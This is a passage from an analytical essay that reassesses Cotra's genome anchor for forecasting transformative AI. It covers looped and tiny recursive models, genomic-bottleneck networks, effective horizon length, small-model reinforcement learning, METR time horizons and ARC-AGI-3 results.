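N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. Repeating a block would be as good as adding new blocks if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

The exponent was 0.46, so a block looped four times is worth about 1.9 ordinary blocks, and one looped eight times is worth 2.6. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

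To reach the anchor's ratio, an ordinary small model would have to loop about 1.7 million times. If φ stayed at 0.46, a looped model with 750 million parameters would then perform like an ordinary one with about 550 billion, while each token would take as much computation as in an ordinary model with more than 10¹⁵ parameters. This estimate extrapolates from eight loops to 1.7 million, and Huginn's results suggest that 550 billion is too high. Better designs could raise the estimate, since passing several parallel streams of information between loops increased φ to 0.65.

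For a fixed amount of compute, adding parameters usually works better than adding loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception with only two loops. After about 600 billion training tokens, the looped model overtook an ordinary one with 50 percent more parameters. The two models took equally long to train, even though the looped one did about 40 percent more arithmetic, because storing fewer layers freed memory and let the chips work more efficiently. Most of the benefit came from the second loop.

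A second loop can also take little extra time on a phone, where much of the running time goes to fetching parameters from memory. Le and colleagues cite a model with 125 million parameters that improved from 46.3 to 47.0 percent on common-sense tests when it used each layer twice in a row. Its running time on an iPhone 13 rose only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds. This gives developers a reason to use a few loops, but not millions.

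### Tiny recursive models

Some much smaller networks repeat their layers hundreds of times to solve puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a test of working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) credits the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, with first showing how well this could work. That model scored 40.3 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI.

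Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design in *Less Is More* (a 2025 paper, unrelated to the one about the word game). The resulting Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both as numbers. In the standard setting, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds, which makes up to 336 passes through the network. If a person takes in four grid squares per second, the ratio is about 2,700 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. People probably take in a grid faster, which would make the ratio higher.

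The model scored 45 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 percent on the second, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists it as the winner of that year's paper award. It solved 87.4 percent of hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 puzzles. A version with twice as many layers and half as many updates to the notes solved 79.5 percent.

The genome anchor relies on this kind of trade, with few parameters, a lot of computation and little data. However, the model only solves puzzles with a definite answer and can't hold a conversation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) also notes that training used many altered copies of the same puzzles, a technique called data augmentation, so the true amount of data was larger than the original set of puzzles.

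### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

An ordinary model can also do more computation by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Whether this raises the ratio depends on what counts as a subjective second. If the written reasoning counts as data, the ratio stays at 8, excluding attention. If only the problem counts, a model that writes 32,000 tokens about a 200-token problem reaches about 1,300 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Ten attempts at the problem would raise this to 13,000, and matching the anchor would take about 10,000 attempts.

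The second way of counting overstates the model's computation per second, because people also keep thinking after they have read a problem. The American math competition AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. Generating 32,000 tokens over 12 minutes takes only about 90 FLOP per parameter per second.

More attempts do not always make up for a smaller model. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B solved 32 percent of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt and 55.6 percent within ten attempts. Qwen3-4B solved 61.3 percent on a single attempt, which took less than a quarter of the computation of the smaller model's ten attempts if the two models' answers were about equally long. The small models that Roberts and colleagues tested beat larger ones by making more attempts, but on much easier tasks.

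### Networks grown from a small genome

Looping and long reasoning reuse the same parameters. A genome instead contains rules for building a brain that has a vast number of distinct connections and can then learn. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that listing every connection in the human cortex would take 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome holds. They tried to imitate this compression with neural networks.

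In their method, each neuron in a large network has a label made of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, the "genome", takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network's connections. The researchers train the large network on its task for several steps, train the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuild the large network from the small one, and repeat.

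The first test was recognizing handwritten digits. The large network had 600,000 parameters and reached about 98 percent accuracy with ordinary training. A genome with about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a network that was 94 percent accurate before further training. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79 percent. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the genome had captured more than the general distribution of connection strengths.

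At four images per subjective second, these two networks perform about 2,600 and 8,300 FLOP per genome parameter. With 1,000-fold compression, a genome of 750 million parameters would encode a network of 750 billion, still more than a thousand times too small for the anchor. SciTechDaily quotes an estimate of 400,000-fold compression from brain to genome, which is also the ratio between the parameter counts of Cotra's ordinary network and her genome anchor.

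Digit recognition is simple and probably needs far fewer than 600,000 parameters, so this network may be unusually easy to compress. The genome trained on digits also didn't help the network learn to recognize clothing, although Shuvaev and colleagues report better transfer on more complex tasks.

A bigger problem for the anchor is that the researchers trained the large network in the ordinary way and then compressed it, so the experiment doesn't test the anchor's assumption that searching directly over the small set of numbers would need less data. In a press release by Diamond, Shuvaev suggests using the method to unfold a language model layer by layer on a phone, which would save memory but not computation.

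### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models have moved in the opposite direction. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without greatly increasing the computation per token. Cotra mentioned an early example, GShard, as the opposite of a model that has few parameters but uses a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues list Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the recent model families that use this design.

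A model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token performs 0.8 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Even the looped model of Gao and colleagues, also a mixture of experts, reaches only about 1.6.

| Design | FLOP per parameter per subjective second | Factor below the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 3 of 30 billion parameters in use | 0.8 | 17 million |
| Ordinary language model | 8 | 1.7 million |
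| Ouro, 4 loops | 32 | 420,000 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 114 | 120,000 |
| Genomic bottleneck, 322-fold compression | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 2,700 | 5,000 |
| Genomic bottleneck, 1,038-fold compression | 8,300 | 1,600 |
| Genome anchor | 13 million | 1 |

### Cotra's doubt, six years later

Read literally, the genome anchor allowed two to five years for designing a suitable architecture, and that time has passed. None of these designs comes close to the computation per parameter in the anchor's model, and those with the highest ratios only recognize digits or solve puzzles. Cotra's skepticism about the literal reading has held up well.

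The experiments also support her concern about training. Huginn's first large run failed because the model produced the same internal state for every token, and in the second it learned to ignore the loops. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops but cut the number to four when training became unstable. Geiping and colleagues saved memory by calculating corrections only for the last eight loops, but this lowered φ to 0.38 in tests by Schwethelm and colleagues. These problems arose with at most tens of repetitions, whereas the anchor's model would use each parameter millions of times.

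Her argument that researchers would already have built such a model if it were easy is weaker, because companies also care about running costs, and this model would be extremely expensive to run. Academic budgets are also small. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of looped models with 58 to 919 million parameters, used 2.7 × 10²² FLOP for all 592 of its training runs, about a fifth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3-0.6B alone.

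A large company could afford a direct test on ordinary text. Training a model with the anchor's ratio on 21 billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Looping would be impractical because each pass has to wait for the one before, so at a millisecond per pass, a single token would take almost half an hour. A genome that unfolds into a very large network would avoid this delay, because the network could do much of its work in parallel, but nobody has yet shown how to train one at that scale.

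## Effective horizon length against token count as the source of the estimate's size

Effective horizon length accounts for even more of the gap between the genome anchor and Qwen3-0.6B than computation per subjective second does. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty for the neural network anchors, where she considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

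### What counts as one data point

Effective horizon length measures how much data it takes to tell whether a small change helped or hurt the model. Under Cotra's full definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the horizon can be longer when feedback is rare or inaccurate, when actions take a long time to have their effects, when luck influences the result, or when the situations that matter most rarely come up.

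| One data point | When the feedback arrives | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | At the next token | A quarter of a second |
| Judging whether a 20-word sentence is true or false | At the end of the sentence | About 5 seconds |
| Playing a game of StarCraft | When the game is won or lost | About 10 minutes |
| Solving a hard college math problem | When the student looks up the answer | About an hour |
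| Living as an animal | When the animal has reproduced or failed to | Months or years |

(The true-or-false example comes from Epoch AI, and the others from Cotra's interview with Filan.)

In the interview, Cotra distinguished long horizons from noisy feedback. Suppose a model is learning to label photographs, and a coin flip determines whether it gets feedback on each label. It will need more photographs, but a computer can process them in parallel because no label depends on another. A model learning to make coffee, by contrast, has to walk to the kitchen, start the pot, wait and pour before anyone can judge the result, even if that judgment is perfectly accurate.

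Cotra was fairly willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as those researchers had already studied. She did not assume the same about horizons, because they had been growing. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 took account of rewards only about 7 seconds ahead. By 2020, programs for Dota and StarCraft looked 5 to 10 minutes ahead. (Her report gives a lower figure for Dota, about 2 minutes.)

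### Why more tokens leave the horizon unchanged

Adding a trillion tokens to the training text adds a trillion data points, but each still lasts a quarter of a subjective second. Longer passages don't lengthen the data points either. At the end of a 32,768-token passage, a model can use information from more than two subjective hours earlier, but it still gets feedback on its prediction one token later.

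Extra text provides more tests of rarely needed skills. In a novel, for example, few words depend on a promise made ten chapters earlier. If one token in a million tests a certain skill, the effective horizon for that skill is about a million tokens, or three days of reading. Training on 12 billion tokens would include 12,000 such tests, and training on 36 trillion would include 36 million. Cotra expected language models to be better at grammar than at keeping a long story consistent, because they get more practice at grammar.

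By the anchor's formula, a model with 750 million parameters needs 21 billion data points. Training on 36 trillion tokens would supply about 1,700 tokens for each, or seven minutes of reading, so the extra training could teach skills with effective horizons of up to roughly seven minutes. The compute-optimal 15 billion tokens would supply less than one token per data point.

Supplying 21 billion data points of 5.5 years each would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ tokens, 400,000 times as many as Alibaba used. The text would also have to contain 21 billion useful tests of long-term skills, which ordinary web pages probably don't.

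### The estimate at different horizons

The table uses the anchor's central values of 750 million parameters and 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. The middle column uses the formula's 21 billion data points, and the last column replaces them with 36 trillion, the number of tokens Qwen3-0.6B was trained on.

| Effective horizon | FLOP with 21 billion data points | FLOP with 36 trillion data points |
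|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 hour | 8 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10³³ |
| 1 week | 1 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 1 year | 7 × 10³³ | 1 × 10³⁷ |
| 5.5 years | 4 × 10³⁴ | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| 32 years | 2 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10³⁸ |

The horizon changes the result by nine orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom. At Cotra's price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, the training run in the middle column would cost about $2 billion with a one-second horizon, $8 trillion with a one-hour horizon and $360 quadrillion with her central value.

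Overtraining has a much smaller effect. Going from 20 to 60,000 tokens per parameter is an increase of 3.5 orders of magnitude. The anchor already assumes slightly more than 20 data points per parameter, so raising the total to 36 trillion multiplies each row by about 1,700, or 3.2 orders of magnitude.

Putting the token counts of today's small models into the formula and changing nothing else raises the estimate for a transformative model to 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP, but this treats every token as if it were 5.5 years of experience. With a horizon of one token, the same 36 trillion data points give 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far less than the anchor's original estimate. Horizon length and token count have to be changed together, because a token count equals the number of data points only when each data point is one token long.

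### How a long task can have a short horizon

Cotra's argument from animal generations assumes that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. By 2020, researchers had made only limited progress on training models to learn this way. If such training requires long horizons, that would help explain the limited progress, although the models may also have been too small.

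Her ways around long horizons included having people reward steps that seem likely to help later and training a model to imitate experts. Both are especially useful if judging an action is easier to learn than choosing one. In that case, a small model could learn to judge actions from relatively few human ratings, then score a much larger model's actions many times.

A model could also learn to make long decisions by dividing them into short steps of reasoning. For example, the owner of a company may decide to sell because the offer is good, and think the offer is good because the company would need many more customers to be worth that much. Each step takes only seconds. The model could learn such steps, combine many of them to reach a decision, and then learn to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, improved in a similar way by learning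 from the results of its own searches.

Skills learned on short tasks may also work on long ones. A model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any in its training data. AI Futures Project argues that people manage long projects with general skills such as planning, organizing and learning what they need along the way. An AI with these skills might need few others to move from one-year projects to projects lasting many years. Astral Codex Ten suggests that very long horizons may be unnecessary, since most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. If the average employee stays at an AI company for less than a year, a series of people with short horizons can already do valuable work there.

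Some jobs consist mostly of shorter episodes. Cotra's example is a venture capitalist, who repeatedly learns about a new company and decides whether to invest. Other tasks require only a few actions at the start, after which a simulation can work out the consequences, probably with much less compute than running the model for the whole period.

Cotra thought developers would need time to build the necessary tools, and she considered horizons of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

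### Averaging short and long data points

Most training would probably include data points of many lengths. The formula depends on their average length, which even a small share of very long data points can dominate.

Cotra illustrates this with a simulated body that is hard to control. Learning to move at all takes a great deal of practice, but the feedback comes after a single step. The model also has to learn to keep moving left, which earns a reward only after 10,000 steps. With N short data points and M long ones, the average horizon is

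(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

If a long data point takes 10,000 steps and every other takes one, the average is 1.01 steps when one in a million is long and about 101 when one in a hundred is. The model might need few long examples to learn a rule as simple as "keep going left". OpenAI's Dota program may have worked somewhat like this, since it won mainly through excellent fast combat, while its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

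Cotra describes three views of what the average might be for a transformative model. In the first, nearly all the training consists of short tasks, especially prediction, and the model transfers what it learns to longer tasks with very little extra training. In the second, which includes the data reading of the genome anchor, long data points account for almost all of the compute. If each long data point lasted 5.5 years, fewer than about one in 48,000 data points could be long if the average were to stay under an hour.

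The third view is a compromise in which short skills transfer partially. A fraction q of the data points have the shortest horizon, one second. The same fraction of the rest have a horizon of ten seconds, the same fraction of what then remains have a horizon of 100 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The results depend strongly on q:

| q | Average horizon | FLOP with 21 billion data points |
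|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.75 | 1.6 hours | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 2 × 10²⁷ |

(Cotra gives the averages for 0.2 and 0.8, and the others follow from the same calculation.)

Each step up in length makes a data point ten times longer and multiplies the number of remaining data points by 1 − q. When q is 0.9, these effects cancel, so every length contributes about equally to the total. The longest data points account for most of the compute when q is below 0.9, and the shortest do when it is above 0.9.

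Cotra began the project favoring the second view but ended up very uncertain. She noted that differing intuitions about this question seemed to explain much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

### Whether GPT-3's horizon was one token or its whole context

Readers of Cotra's report disagreed about how to apply the definition to a language model. Some took the horizon to be the length of a data point in training, which would give GPT-3 a horizon of one token because it got feedback on every token.

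Others argued that the horizon should be set by the task people want the model to do, and that predicting text only prepares the model for it. GPT-3 could take in up to 2,048 tokens at once, so it could handle tasks with horizons of up to that length, or about eight and a half minutes. If each data point were that long, its 300 billion training tokens would amount to only about 150 million data points. One argument for this view is that a personal assistant should be harder to build than a program that summarizes articles, even if both start from the same language model. The horizon is the only input in the formula that could represent this difference.

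The formula fits the one-token reading much better. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, it requires about 1.7 trillion data points. The 300 billion tokens are about a sixth of that, while 150 million passages are less than a ten-thousandth. This is only weak evidence about the right definition, because Cotra based the formula's constants largely on experiments in next-token prediction.

Cotra's text gives some support to both sides. In a footnote, she observes that the tasks GPT-3 did well would mostly take a person less than a minute, and describes this as consistent with a short effective horizon "on downstream tasks". But the formula for training compute uses the length of the data points the model was trained on. The underlying disagreement is about how well a model trained on one-token data points transfers to tasks that take much longer.

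### An experiment with handwritten digits

Some critics doubted that horizon length was a real property of training, because researchers who study scaling laws had not needed it to explain their results. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tests this directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward.

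Hilton and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. Each answer immediately earned a reward of 1 or 0, but the researchers made the training algorithm spread the credit over a window that included earlier answers, as if any of them might have caused the reward. They varied the window's length, h, from 1 to 256 answers.

Their theory predicts how much random variation there will be in the updates to the network:

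variation = Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the variation that comes from the task itself, and Π measures the effect of giving credit to the wrong answers. With h = 1, the second term disappears because only the correct answer gets credit. Developers can compensate for more variation by averaging each update over proportionally more data, so the amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy should be about

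data = a + b × h.

The number of answers needed to reach 99 percent accuracy rose roughly linearly with horizon length, although the fit was worse at short horizons and for the larger networks.

This partly supports Cotra's formula, which makes data proportional to the horizon and so has no constant a. The difference is small at long horizons but can be large at short ones. If a is 1,000 times b, for example, increasing the horizon from 1 to 1,000 only about doubles the data, whereas Cotra's formula multiplies it by 1,000. Hilton and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the constant is ever negligible in realistic tasks. If it never is, the anchor overstates how much more data long horizons require.

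A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to be compute-optimal on Dota as on digits with a horizon of one. Longer horizons plausibly explain part of this difference, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

The digit task is also unrealistically easy because each digit is independent of the last, so the network never has to discover a long series of actions that leads to a reward. According to WisPaper's (2026) summary of a paper on training agents for long tasks, the chance of finding such a series by trial and error falls exponentially with its length. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 8 percent of the time, but will complete 200 only once in about 28,000 attempts. If it fails at the fiftieth step, training also penalizes the 49 correct steps before it. In the experiments WisPaper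 describes, performance collapsed when the models trained on longer tasks, and the proposed remedy was to shorten the effective horizon.

Data requirements could therefore grow faster than the horizon if developers used only trial and error on very long tasks. The anchor's horizon is hundreds of millions of times longer than a token, and no experiment has tested a range close to that. Hilton and colleagues' largest horizon was 256 times their smallest.

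### Reinforcement learning on small models

Some small language models were trained on much longer data points, called episodes. In each episode, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a problem, a program checks the answer, and the whole text, often thousands of tokens, receives a single reward.

Two projects from 2025 are useful examples because both used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepScaleR, from researchers in Berkeley, trained the model on math problems. ProRL, from Nvidia, trained it on math, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The episode counts in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of updates by the number of answers per update.

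| | DeepScaleR | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems | about 40,000 | about 136,000 |
| Episodes | about 2.5 million | about 8 million |
| Maximum tokens per episode | 8,000, later 16,000 and 24,000 | 8,000, later 16,000 |
| Maximum subjective time per episode | 34 minutes to 1.7 hours | 34 minutes to 1.1 hours |

Most of DeepScaleR's episodes were shorter than the maximum. Even if all of them had reached it, they would have totaled about 35 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the 18 trillion used to train the Qwen2.5 models that DeepScaleR was derived from. The average horizon over the model's entire training was therefore still almost exactly one token.

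For 1.5 billion parameters, the anchor's formula requires about 37 billion data points. DeepScaleR used roughly 15,000 times fewer episodes, and ProRL about 4,500 times fewer. Even so, DeepScaleR raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME math competition from about 29 to 43 percent. We would expect this under Cotra's first view, in which the model gets most of its skill from training on prediction and a small amount of longer-horizon training builds on it.

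These ratios make the result look more impressive than it is, because both projects started from a model that had already learned to reason. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of worked answers from R1, a far larger model. Reinforcement learning improved a skill the small model had mostly acquired by imitation, another of the shortcuts Cotra listed.

The length of an episode may also understate the effective horizon. One correct answer is weak evidence that a change helped, so both projects compared several answers to the same problem, often 16. Counting those 16 as one data point would raise the maximum horizon for DeepScaleR to about 27 hours and further reduce the number of data points. With either count, the horizon falls in the range of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

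These projects are good evidence that a small model can improve at tasks lasting minutes or hours with far fewer long data points than the formula requires. They are much weaker evidence about horizons of years, because the anchor's central horizon is about 28,000 times longer than DeepScaleR's longest episode, and few years-long tasks have answers that a program can check. Neither project tried to train a model to learn new skills as efficiently as a human, which was Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons.

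### METR's time horizon

The research group METR publishes a well-known measure with a name similar to effective horizon length. METR (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a given predicted chance of completing, usually 50 percent. METR tests the model on many tasks, fits a curve to its success rate and reads the time horizon from the curve.

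Newer models can do longer tasks. A review on emptysqua.re gives task lengths of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Effective horizon length | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | How a model gets feedback in training | What a trained model can do |
| Unit | Time the model needs to process data, at human speed | Time a person needs for the task |
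| How it is obtained | Estimated from the type of training | Measured in tests |
| A higher value means | More compute for training | A more capable model |

A model can complete a 12-hour task without training on 12-hour data points. According to AI Futures Project, GPT-4, which learned mostly by predicting text, succeeded about 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person a minute. At four tokens per second, a minute is 240 times as long as one token. The group also notes that its definition of horizon length differs from Cotra's.

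Cotra's short-horizon anchor describes the feedback used in training, which is easy to confuse with the length of the tasks a trained model can do. The anchor allows for a model that learns from data points a few seconds long and then does much longer tasks. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule it out, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. If anything, success on such tasks makes the anchor more plausible, because it suggests that skills learned from short data points transfer well to longer tasks.

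But it's unclear from METR's results how much of the improvement comes from transfer, because developers have also been adding reinforcement learning on longer tasks. The time horizon is also an imperfect guide to a model's economic effect. METR (2026) says that doubling it does not double the share of work a model can automate. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

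## How the estimate should be revised, and what forecasters have done

Overtraining raised the training compute of a 0.6-billion-parameter model 3,000-fold, but it brought the model no closer to the horizon or the brain-sized computation that the genome anchor assumes. People who agree on these facts could still choose to drop the anchor, leave it unchanged, or keep only the reading in which the genome limits the number of long data points.

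### Dropping the anchor

The case for dropping the genome anchor is that a model's size doesn't determine how much data it needs. Alibaba used 110 times as much compute to train Qwen3-0.6B as BLOOM's developers used for a model of almost the same size. The data needed also depends on how well the model has to perform, which Cotra's formula doesn't specify. By the refitted loss formula, a model with 750 million parameters needs about 36 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.5 and about 900 billion to reach 2.3, and it can never reach 2.2. The genome supplies only the parameter count, so on this argument it provides no information about training compute.

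However, the anchor estimates the minimum compute for a transformative model, and developers overtrain small models mainly to save on running costs. Small models can use 36 trillion tokens, but that doesn't show that 21 billion data points are too few. Critics would have to argue that a transformative model with so few parameters would need to be exceptionally good for its size, and so would need far more data than the minimum. That is plausible, but it justifies raising the estimate and widening its range rather than dropping it.

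### Leaving the anchor as it was

On this view, small language models match the genome anchor's parameter count but not its computation or its horizon, so training them on more text does little to test the anchor.

This defense is right about the small models. But anyone who makes it has to say what would count as evidence against the anchor, because testing the full anchor directly would be unaffordable. Larger language models provide some evidence about the horizon, because the best ones can complete tasks that take people many hours, although they were trained mostly to predict single tokens. If such skills keep transferring to longer tasks, a transformative model may not need billions of data points that each last years.

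### Keeping the genome as a limit on long data points

Overtraining on text doesn't affect Cotra's reading of the genome as an estimate of data. The extra tokens are all short data points, and she uses the genome only to estimate how many long data points a large network needs.

A simple calculation supports the formula's estimate of 21 billion episodes. The genome holds 6 billion bits, so evolution can't have stored more than that in it about how to learn and plan. A pass-or-fail test result carries at most one bit, so a developer who wanted to teach a model 6 billion bits from such results alone would need at least 6 billion episodes, which is not far from the formula's estimate.

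But a model doesn't have to learn all of this from results. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and text written by people contains a great deal about how people learn and plan. DeepScaleR's developers greatly improved a small model's mathematics with only about 2.5 million episodes, after it had learned from text and from a larger model's answers. The genome may therefore limit how much there is to learn, but it is a poor guide to how many long episodes are needed. (It isn't a strict limit on that number either, since most episodes carry much less than one bit.)

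It also doesn't show how long each episode must be. If each of the 21 billion data points takes an hour, the estimate falls from 4 × 10³⁴ to 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The horizon is therefore the input that most needs revising. The number of data points can stay near 21 billion, with more room for error on the high side.

### Cotra's video-game test

Cotra also proposed a cheaper test of the anchor. People typically need several hours of play to learn an unfamiliar video game well, and she assumed an effective horizon of one hour for training a model to do the same. She also assumed that the model would need at least a tenth of the computing power of a mouse brain. A mouse brain has about 10¹² synapses, so she set the model's computation at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The mouse genome is about as long as the human one, which leaves the parameter count at 750 million. With one hour-long data point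 per parameter, training would take

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

At her price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, this comes to $2.7 million, though she gives $2.25 million. An ordinary network would have cost about $200 million. Several researchers had tried to train models that learn this way, so she considered their lack of success by 2020 "substantial evidence against this hypothesis".

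However, this calculation uses one data point per parameter, while Cotra's own formula requires about 28 for a model of this size. With 21 billion data points, the test would take 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $76 million, more than a third of the price for an ordinary network. Two years later, she concluded that compute in 2020 had been almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed, which brings the cost back down to about $8 million. A large company could have paid that, but it would have been an expensive experiment at the time. The lack of such a model in 2020 was therefore weaker evidence against the anchor than she thought.

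Genome-sized language models have since reached the original compute budget. Training Qwen3-0.6B used about half of it, Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter model about three quarters, and Qwen3-1.7B more than all of it. None has come close to 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What models can do on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games released in March 2026, is similar to the task Cotra had in mind. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of allowed actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level, compared with how many first-time human players take. A score of 100 percent means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

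The games are shorter than the one in Cotra's calculation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public took part in the human tests and attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about one every ten minutes.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard harness from a provider adapter. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

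| Model | Date of result | Standard or official set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It used a compact notation of its own to record the positions of objects and the rules it had worked out, then used these notes to plan.

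Some of the rise in scores comes from better harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning and condense its history. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent without changing its parameters. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The model could evidently learn these games much better than its official score suggested.

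These are all very large models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that runs offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. The system learns each game by trying short series of actions and recording confirmed rules and failed guesses in files, so its parameters don't change during play. Its language model still has 176 billion parameters, more than 200 times the number of bytes in the genome.

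Results for much smaller models come mostly from the earlier ARC tests, which use static puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Its training data included the test puzzles, with their answers hidden, so it did much of its learning during training. In Cotra's test, a model has to learn a new game after training, by exploring it.

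### Whether a language model is a fair test

Qwen3-0.6B has had more than enough experience for Cotra's test, if experience is measured in hours. At four tokens per second, its 36 trillion training tokens amount to 2.5 billion hours of reading, over three times the 750 million hours in her calculation. But the model got feedback on one token at a time and never had to spend an hour learning something new. It also does only about a twentieth of the computation per subjective second that the test assumes. If it failed at unfamiliar games, that would be very weak evidence against the anchor.

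The success of large models is more informative about the horizon. These models learned to pick up new games without the billions of data points, each years long, called for in the anchor, although developers haven't disclosed how much they trained the models on games or other long tasks. This supports the idea that quick learning can develop from shorter tasks, but it doesn't show that a model with 750 million parameters could learn the same way.

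It also isn't clear that ordinary networks did as well as Cotra expected. She estimated that one able to pass the test would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used almost twice that for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, yet the best model scored under 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 came out two years later. Poor harnesses explain part of the low score. ARC-AGI-3 is also a limited test of learning, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

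A fairer test of the anchor is now feasible. Cotra's video-game model performs 133 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, compared with 13 million for the full anchor, and the looped model Huginn already reaches 114. A developer could build a looped model with 750 million parameters and train it on 750 million hour-long games, one per parameter. The forward passes would take less compute than Alibaba used for Qwen3-1.7B. If the model then learned unfamiliar games as quickly as people do, that would be evidence for the anchor. Failure would be weaker evidence against it unless the training used closer to 21 billion games.

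### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from around 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because much faster research would soon produce the more capable models.

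Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, because AI research offers large amounts of code to train on and many small improvements that a program can test quickly. Cotra therefore gave more weight to short horizons. These included a new hypothesis, with a horizon of about one second, in which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

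This change weakens the genome anchor more than overtraining does, because it removes the main reason for assuming horizons of years. In 2022 she still thought it would be expensive to train a model to learn as efficiently as a person, and she had seen little evidence to the contrary. She said she would be impressed if a model trained on various video games could then learn a new one decently in a few hours. Today's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to that.

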